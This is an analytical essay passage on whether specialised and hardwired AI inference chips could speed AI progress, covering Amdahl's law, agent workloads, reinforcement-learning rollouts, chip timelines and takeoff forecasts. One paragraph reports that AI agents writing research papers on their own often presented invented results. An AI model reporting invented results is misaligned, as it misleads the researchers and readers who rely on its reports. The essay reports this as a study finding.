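An operator can also split a token budget across several independent attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues split the largest budget across ten attempts, the success rate rose from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. In these figures, a task counts as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds. That is fair for a program with good tests or a proof that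 software can check, but with an essay or a business plan, someone would have to read all ten attempts to choose one.

Agents can also work on separate tasks, which increases the amount of work done without making any agent more capable. Total throughput then matters more than speed for one user. *JS²* (2026), a study of agent scheduling, found that as more requests arrive at once, waiting in a queue replaces decoding as the main delay.

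A larger model computes a different function, so it could give better answers directly. If the energy per weight fell tenfold, a dense model with ten times as many weights would use the same energy per token. Memory capacity could also grow without any hardwiring. Ma and Patterson favour stacking flash memory as HBM is stacked. One stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for HBM at the same bandwidth, and they expect this to make much larger models affordable. Flash wears out with repeated writing, but weights seldom change during inference. But the flash stack would draw up to twice the power, so it would add capacity without saving energy.

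Training a model with ten times the weights on the same amount of text still takes about ten times as much arithmetic, and hardwired chips can't do any of it. Cheap inference could make the training cost easier to justify, because the developer could spread it over many more tokens.

### Faster answers and Amdahl's law

Some reasoning can't be divided among agents, because each step depends on the one before. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a large matrix multiplication takes about 100 microseconds on an A100 running efficiently. A model that does 200 of them in sequence needs 20 milliseconds per token, which is 50 tokens a second. At that speed, a chain of a million tokens takes five and a half hours. It takes 22 minutes at the 750 tokens a second that Cerebras reached with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a minute at the HC1's 17,000, though with a far weaker model. Generating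 the same chain faster doesn't improve the answer, but it makes long reasoning practical when someone is waiting for the result.

In the comments on that post, an engineer who works on inference chips argued that research and development would run into the limits of the physical world long before it ran into the limits of such hardware. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how soon this happens. If model output takes up a share p of the total time and new hardware makes it k times faster, the whole task speeds up by

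1 / (1 − p + p/k)

Faster inference shortens only the part of a research cycle spent generating model output. If that part takes 5 days of a ten-day cycle, making it ten times faster cuts it to half a day and the whole cycle to 5.5 days, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If it takes 9 of the ten days, the cycle shrinks to 1.9 days, a speed-up of 5.3 times. Even with instant output, the speed-ups would be only 2 and 10 times.

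Several groups have measured how long agents spend waiting for the model. *JS²* covers web searches and short coding problems. *SPORK* (2026) covers database work, web searches and browsing, and *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers coding and retrieving local documents. *AgentCgroup* (2026) covers coding agents that start in a fresh software environment for each task. The last column applies Amdahl's law to their figures.

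| Study | Task | Model's share of the time | Speed-up if the model were 10× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JS²* | Short coding problems | 99.9% | 9.9× |
| *JS²* | Web search | 60–72% | 2.2–2.8× |
| *SPORK* | Databases, web search, browsing | 63–84% | 2.3–4.1× |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Coding | at most 61% | up to 2.2× |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Retrieving local documents | at most 38% | up to 1.5× |
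| *AgentCgroup* | Coding, including start-up | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7× |

The coding results disagree so much because the tasks differ. A short program runs almost instantly, while a change to a large project means installing packages and running long tests. People add delays too. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed about 253,000 tool calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which took 418 hours in total. The tools were not running for nearly a fifth of that time, and the study suggests that some of it was spent waiting for approval. Operators could speed up much of this without new AI chips, and would have more reason to do so once the model was no longer the slowest part.

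### How far AI research waits for tokens

Research depends on experiments, which take time however fast the model writes. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents produce 117 computer science papers on their own. All three agents spent most of their time on the experiments, a stage that includes writing code, so faster token generation would shorten some of it. Quality was a bigger problem than speed. None of the papers was good enough for a leading conference, and many reported invented results or had experiments that were too small. Zhang and colleagues repeated some of the work on a faster GPU and ruled out computing power as the cause. Faster chips would only have produced the same weak papers sooner, though the agents used models from early 2026 and newer ones may do better.

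Human researchers split their time among even more activities. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) surveyed 31 doctoral students in computer systems, who spent 21.5 percent of their time designing algorithms and 20.1 percent evaluating them. If AI did both instantly, their research would go 1.7 times faster. They would still have to choose problems, build test systems and write up results. As AI does more of the work, people could also spend more of their time checking whether it has designed and run experiments correctly, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026).

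Many experiments at large AI companies are training runs, which faster inference doesn't shorten. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs used less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest went to experiments and models that were never released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has really improved a model.

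Nobody knows how much progress a company could make with far more AI researchers and the same number of chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites one attempt to measure this and describes it as inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or at least asking managers how much they would gain from doubling each. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds mixed evidence on how much limited computing would hold research back, and no direct evidence on the effect of other slow processes. Model output seems unlikely to make up 90 percent of work that depends on training runs, so the 1.8-fold example is probably closer to the truth than the 5.3-fold one.

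Native chips could still help with experiments by freeing GPUs. If a company used half its GPUs for inference and moved that work to native chips, it would have twice as many GPUs for research. Each experiment would take as long as before, but researchers could run more of them at once.

### Reinforcement learning with fixed weights

Inference hardware does not help with a model's initial training, which runs on GPUs and uses existing text. It can help more with reinforcement learning, because the model writes much of its own training material. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides each reinforcement learning step into three phases.

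1. The model writes answers to a set of problems. A typical step for a model with 32 billion weights uses about 8,000 answers.
2. Programs or other models score the answers.
3. The training system adjusts the weights, and the model writes the next answers with the new weights.

Writing the answers takes most of the time in reinforcement learning for reasoning models. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements of about 70 percent, 85 percent and, for long answers, over 90 percent. According to *SortedRL* (2026), this phase takes 15 to 20 minutes per step for a leading 32-billion-weight reasoning model, and memory bandwidth is the main limit on its speed. Limited memory bandwidth is the problem native hardware solves best.

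Amdahl's law applies here too. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) tested a method in which a fast drafting process proposes several tokens and the full model checks them together. The method made text generation 1.77 times faster, but the whole training step only 1.41 times faster. Generation took 65 to 72 percent of the step time in these tests, so making it ten times faster would make each step 2.4 to 2.8 times faster.

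Hardwired chips can't deliver even this much, because the weights change after every training step. Taalas needs two months per model, while a model in training gets new weights roughly every half-hour. The method depends on fresh answers, so developers can't keep using those from the old weights. Groq and Cerebras chips avoid the problem because their memory is writable.

Adapters partly solve this problem, since the developer could update them on every chip after each step. They should have enough room for what the model learns from its scores. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so a thousand steps of 8,000 answers provide at most 8 million bits. At 16 bits per number, adapters for four layers of 4,096 neurons could store that much, and a language model has many more layers. But training might still not find good values for the adapter, and the adapter would be useless with the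 next model.

Memory for long answers is a more immediate obstacle. The training runs in *SortedRL* allow up to 16,000 tokens per answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the KV cache for one answer of that length would take up more silicon than the entire HC1.

A hardwired chip could still do other jobs in training. It could draft tokens for a newer version of its model to check on GPUs, though the drafts would get worse as the two versions diverged. It could also score answers, but scoring already takes very little time. It seems better suited to writing worked examples for other models to learn from, because developers can collect those once and reuse them.

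## How soon redesigned hardware could speed up AI progress

A new kind of chip usually takes two years or more to get from design to customers, and algorithms and ordinary GPUs keep improving in the meantime. Redesigned hardware could still add a great deal to AI progress in the 2030s. But some forecasters now expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, before any chip whose design starts today is likely to be in use.

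### From a design to a working data centre

Engineers can spend years simulating a chip, checking it for errors and turning it into a layout, as Burt (2026) reports in *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*. Google's first TPU entered regular service about two years after the project started, and Taalas launched its first product two and a half years after its founding.

Taalas's two-month turnaround applies only to putting another model on a chip it has already developed. According to The Kaitchup, it includes manufacture by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The HC1, launched in February 2026, runs a model from 19 months earlier, July 2024. That gap is consistent with the two-month figure, because Taalas was still developing the chip for much of that time and may have chosen a small, familiar model.

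New manufacturing technology takes longer to introduce than a new chip design. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought essay by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, notes that a factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay. But when the Dutch company ASML improves the machines that print the finest circuits, the new machines first have to be built and installed in factories. The chips then need a data centre to run in, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build.

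| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Put a new model on an existing hardwired chip | 2 months | Taalas |
| Train a new leading model | 3 months | Forethought |
| Fit new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | many months | Forethought |
| Develop a new kind of chip | 2 to 2.5 years | Google's TPU, Taalas's HC1 |
| Build a gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years | Epoch AI |
| Build a chip factory | years | Forethought |

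A company can save time by building the data centre while it designs the chip, or by putting the new chips into an existing data centre.

A new chip also has to win market share before it affects total computing power. If a tenth of all spending on AI chips went to one with ten times the performance per dollar, the computing power bought would rise to 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times its previous level. In favourable conditions, a new chip can spread quickly. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rose from 20 percent of the spending tracked by Epoch AI in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 percent a year later. A start-up would struggle to match that, because Nvidia already had the customers, software and factory capacity. Google's TPUs are a more encouraging example for specialised chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the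 second and third quarters of 2026.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips companies can make, according to *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). The HC1 doesn't use this memory, so hardwired chips like it could add to the world's computing power without taking memory away from GPUs. They would still compete with GPUs for capacity in the factories that make processors.

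### How long a hardwired chip keeps its lead

Suppose a hardwired chip produces tokens at a tenth of what they cost on a GPU running the same model. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the computation needed for answers of a given quality threefold every year. The GPU can switch to each new model, but the hardwired chip can't. Its lead lasts

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

counted from the day the developer finished the model, since algorithms keep improving while the chip is in the factory.

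Recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (discussed in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). If the estimate applies to algorithms, one year now brings two years' worth of improvement, so a threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold. The conversion is rough because METR's figure covers all of one company's AI progress and doesn't measure the cost of running models.

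Rival chips are also improving. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. The last column of the table includes this growth.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Lead over an unchanged GPU | Lead over improving GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 3× | 25 months | 18 months |
| 1.3 times as fast | 4.2× | 19 months | 15 months |
| Twice as fast | 9× | 13 months | 11 months |
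| Three times as fast | 27× | 8 months | 7 months |

Under METR's central estimate, a chip that reached customers two months after its model was finished would stay ahead for about nine more months, though its lead would shrink over that time. A chip that arrived 19 months after its model, as the HC1 did, would have no lead left at launch.

GPUs can also improve in jumps much larger than 49 percent. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports Nvidia's measurements of coding agents running on its new Vera Rubin system, which delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 system and cut the cost per token 35-fold. Faster arithmetic can explain only a small part of this, since Rubin's peak 8-bit efficiency is just 2.6 times that of the much older H100. Most of the gain must come from memory, networking and software, and perhaps from comparing the systems at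 a speed where the GB300 performs poorly. Even so, one GPU generation could eliminate a tenfold lead on this kind of work.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A hardwired chip is safest in jobs where an old model is good enough and fast replies matter, such as voice assistants. For difficult work, customers may want the newest model even if an old one costs a tenth as much.

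### The hardware lottery

Specialised hardware can also slow the search for better algorithms. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if a rival idea is better. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades. Researchers knew how to train them with backpropagation by the 1980s, but the networks only became practical at a large scale once GPUs, which companies had developed for video games, turned out to suit them.

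Specialised chips can keep an old architecture in use after a more efficient one is invented. Suppose they run today's architecture at a tenth of the cost of GPUs, and a new architecture needs only a fifth of the computation but runs only on GPUs. Each answer from the new architecture costs twice as much, so companies keep the old one. With a comparable specialised chip, the new architecture would have cost a fifth as much as the old one.

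Current hardware also suits some ways of learning better than others. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell points out that GPUs are much better at training a Transformer on existing text than at generating new tokens, which a model must do to gather its own experience. Chips that generate tokens quickly could make learning from experience more attractive, if they could also load new weights as the model learned.

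Wright and colleagues respond to such worries by arguing that one large model can now justify its own chip. Their argument is more convincing for architectures than for weights. Transformers have dominated language modelling for years, so a chip that runs any Transformer has a good chance of staying useful, but a chip with fixed weights depends on customers wanting one particular model. Chips with fixed weights would also discourage changes in architecture, because a complete first version costs about four times as much as new weights for an existing design, according to an estimate by Liu and colleagues.

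Hardwired chips would probably distort research less than specialised training chips would, because researchers would still try out new ideas on GPUs. But developers already adjust their models to make them cheap to run, for example by sharing attention entries to save memory. If most inference moved to hardwired chips, developers would have a strong reason to leave the rest of their models' design mostly unchanged.

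### Three feedback loops

So far, human engineers have set the pace of hardware development. Forethought's essay considers what would happen if AI took over their work. It describes three feedback loops, in which better AI improves software, chip technology or chip production, which in turn produces better AI. It measures the room for growth in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

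| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training new models | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Updating factories and printing chips | about 65% | about 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, with robots | Building factories | about 80% | about 5 orders of magnitude, using energy captured on Earth |

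Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate software research first, because that research takes place entirely on computers and AI companies can collect all the data they need from their own work. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice and testing an idea can require physical experiments. They expect factories to be automated last because that requires advanced robots.

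Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much improvement each doubling of research effort brings. Let r be the number of times the technology doubles in performance when total research effort doubles once. If better chips run proportionally more AI researchers, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes as long as the last if r = 1, twice as long if r = 0.5, and only 57 percent as long if r = 5. Historically, doubling the resources spent on hardware research has produced about five doublings in computing performance per dollar (r ≈ 5), so the feedback loop looks strong at first sight.

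The essay estimates that if capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have in the past, six orders of magnitude of growth from chip technology would be worth about two jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software could add about four more.

### How well the chip estimates hold up

The historical figure of five doublings covers all research spending, including laboratories and test factories, while the AI supplies only the thinking. If thinking and equipment each account for half the results, doubling the thinking alone gives 2.5 doublings, and the loop still accelerates. The loop stops accelerating if thinking accounts for less than a fifth of the results. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that the figure must come down for this reason and because chips are nearing physical limits, but they expect it to stay above one.

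The second reason seems more serious. Much of the past gain in GPUs came from shorter number formats and more complex instructions, and Nvidia has nearly used up both. The essay expects only about two orders of magnitude of improvement from the current kind of chip technology, which agrees well with the 150-fold improvement that the median silicon limit leaves at 8 bits. The other four orders of magnitude depend on technology that nobody has yet turned into a product, so past returns on research are a poor guide to how hard it will be to develop.

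Delays matter more than either of these points for the near future. The formula includes no delay between designing better chips and using them. But if each doubling needs at least nine months for manufacture (an assumed figure), the first two orders of magnitude would take at least five years and all six at least fifteen, however fast the AI thinks. If each nine-month step instead brought a tenfold improvement, all six could take as little as four and a half years. AI could also find ways to speed up manufacturing, as predicted in the essay. Even so, we can infer little about the next two or three years from a 65 percent chance that the loop eventually accelerates.

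At the current rate of 49 percent a year, performance per dollar would take about 12 years to grow 100-fold and 35 years to grow a million-fold. Epoch AI's measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doesn't count as progress by itself. But the measure uses peak arithmetic speed, so it barely reflects the memory traffic that native hardware is meant to eliminate.

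Chip production also has limits. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue that a shortage of skilled people makes a cumulative total of more than 10³⁶ operations by 2034 unlikely. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and would need about 21 million years to perform that many operations, so the shortage rules out only extreme growth in chip production. AI that could do the work of the missing experts might remove the limit.

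### AI in chip design by late 2026

AI already helps design chips, but mostly by speeding up parts of a long process. Burt reports that Nvidia is working with Cadence and Synopsys, the two main suppliers of chip-design software. Cadence announced an AI agent for designing and checking chips in February 2026. Tim Costa, who runs Nvidia's computational engineering, told reporters that AI lets engineers explore far more designs and run accurate simulations more often.

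Nvidia also uses its current CPU, Vera, to design its successor, Rosa. In early tests, Vera ran design software from Cadence and Synopsys 1.5 times as fast as a competing AMD processor. If running such software took up half of a three-year project, that speedup would save six months. Rosa is due in 2028, so a company with the best AI tools and its own fast processors still plans its products about two years ahead.

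A more radical approach is to let a program design the whole chip for a particular model. In *From LLM to Silicon*, Ganti and Xu (2026) describe such a program from their company, XgenSilicon.

1. The program reads the neural network and proposes a grid of small processor cores. It also chooses the size of each core's memory and arithmetic units.
2. A mathematical model estimates the design's power, area and speed. The speed is the lowest of three limits, which depend on the arithmetic, the memory and the links between cores.
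3. The program turns these estimates into a score and uses reinforcement learning to adjust about 30 settings until it finds a better design.

It produced designs for seven manufacturing processes, from 28 to 3 nanometres, without manual adjustment. For Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, it predicted 29,809 tokens a second at 3 nanometres, 1.75 times the speed of the HC1.

The prediction comes from the model, not from a manufactured chip, and is hard to accept as it stands. The design keeps all the weights in the cores' own memory. At the density of Cerebras's SRAM, that memory would cover nearly ten times the area of the HC1. The speed formula also allows for up to a twofold gain from drafting several tokens at once.

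The automation matters more than the predicted speed. If a program could turn a finished model into a reliable chip layout in days, every new architecture could have its own chip, and the hardware lottery would matter much less. But engineers would still have to check the layout, and a factory would need months to make the chip.

### Sudden, slow or steady

One forecast is that AI will redesign its own hardware and gain a large, one-off improvement. Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit partly supports this, since it implies that much better hardware is possible. In the discussion of Cannell's post, one participant expected the first superintelligent AI agents to make reversible computers practical fairly quickly. Cannell replied that these computers don't seem much easier to build than quantum computers.

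Cannell expects a slow takeoff. New GPUs take months or years to arrive, and in his view chip technology is already close to the best possible trade-offs between speed, size and energy. He also thinks algorithms have little room left to improve. He compares this to the history of games consoles, where programmers soon reached the limits of each new machine, and no amount of skill would make a modern game run on a 1970s Atari. But each new console allowed further software improvements, and new AI hardware might do the same.

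Part of Cannell's case is out of date. In 2023 he counted fewer than a million high-end GPUs worldwide and calculated that together they could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. He used this to argue that an AI could not retrain itself at a much higher level within a week. Colossus 2 alone now exceeds that total. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times the top of his range for human-level AI, would take it about eight days at full speed. His point about the time needed to make new chips still holds.

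Several replies take a middle position. One participant expected software to improve by one to three orders of magnitude, with about two orders of magnitude coming within 6 to 12 months, before slow, expensive hardware changes held it back. Cannell favoured a model of long-run economic growth that predicts an extreme acceleration around 2047. He thought brain-like hardware might not be necessary before the 2030s.

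The third forecast is steady growth. Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, thought it moderately likely that three-dimensional chips would keep hardware improving until 2040 while special-purpose chips added nothing. Her more optimistic estimate was that special-purpose chips would bring a gain of up to tenfold. She also described a world in which slow memory allowed training runs to grow only threefold by 2030, which would have delayed GPT-5 until 2040. Instead, the computation used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and OpenAI has already released GPT-6 models.

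Epoch AI's recent figures fit steady growth best. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note some signs of a further slowdown, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. With performance per dollar rising 1.5-fold a year, more than half of the growth must come from higher spending.

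The capacity to run agents is growing faster than computing power. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same period. The difference shows how much programmable chips can still gain from better memory and faster links. Li and Bye estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models.

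These growth rates show how much time a one-off hardware gain would be worth.

| Gain across all new AI chips | Growth in chip sales that it equals | Growth in agent capacity that it equals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× (a tenth of spending goes to chips that are ten times better) | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10× | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000× | 7.5 years | 4.5 years |

A tenfold gain would bring the computing power expected in 2029 forward to about mid-2026. That is a large effect, but later progress would speed up only if the extra computing power also sped up the research that produces the next gain, as in Forethought's feedback loops. The evidence favours steady growth with occasional jumps like this one, at least while people do most of the chip design. A thousandfold jump looks very unlikely in the next few years, since the largest gains predicted for hardwired chips shrink to about tenfold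 or less when compared with well-batched GPUs.

### Forecasts shorter than a chip generation

All of this assumes that redesigned hardware will have several years to affect AI progress. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now doubt that. In a November 2026 update, they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

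Their main evidence is METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, from which they calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this much acceleration by November was under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. Several simple extrapolations suggest that the superhuman researcher will arrive between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, but these methods aren't independent because most rely on recent data from the same company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports a range of other reactions in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while many people remain sceptical of such short timelines.

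If Lifland and colleagues are right, native hardware that isn't already close to production will arrive too late to help create the first superhuman AI researcher. A chip begun in December 2026 would reach customers around the end of 2028 if it took as long as Google's first TPU. Only the kinds of hardware that companies already sell, such as Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, Groq's LPUs and Cerebras's wafers, could matter in 2027. Taalas might be an exception, since it planned to start deploying its second-generation chip in the winter. With a two-month turnaround, a model finished in June 2027 could be running on hardwired chips in August, but only if Taalas can make a large model work across many chips.

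Hardware would become more important after that point. Suppose superhuman AI researchers arrive in mid-2027, take two months to design a new chip and wait nine months for its manufacture. The chip would appear in mid-2028, after software had improved for about a year without it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider two versions of what could follow. In one, rapid software progress stalls after about three orders of magnitude, and further progress depends on slower gains from chips and factories. In the other, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before progress slows. They also describe a gradual version, in which acceleration requires new factories as well as better software and chip designs.

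Patel's date of 2030 would leave time for one new kind of chip, or perhaps two. A deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues recommend, would help hardwired chips in particular. If developers stopped releasing better models for several years, a chip with fixed weights could stay useful long enough to repay its cost.
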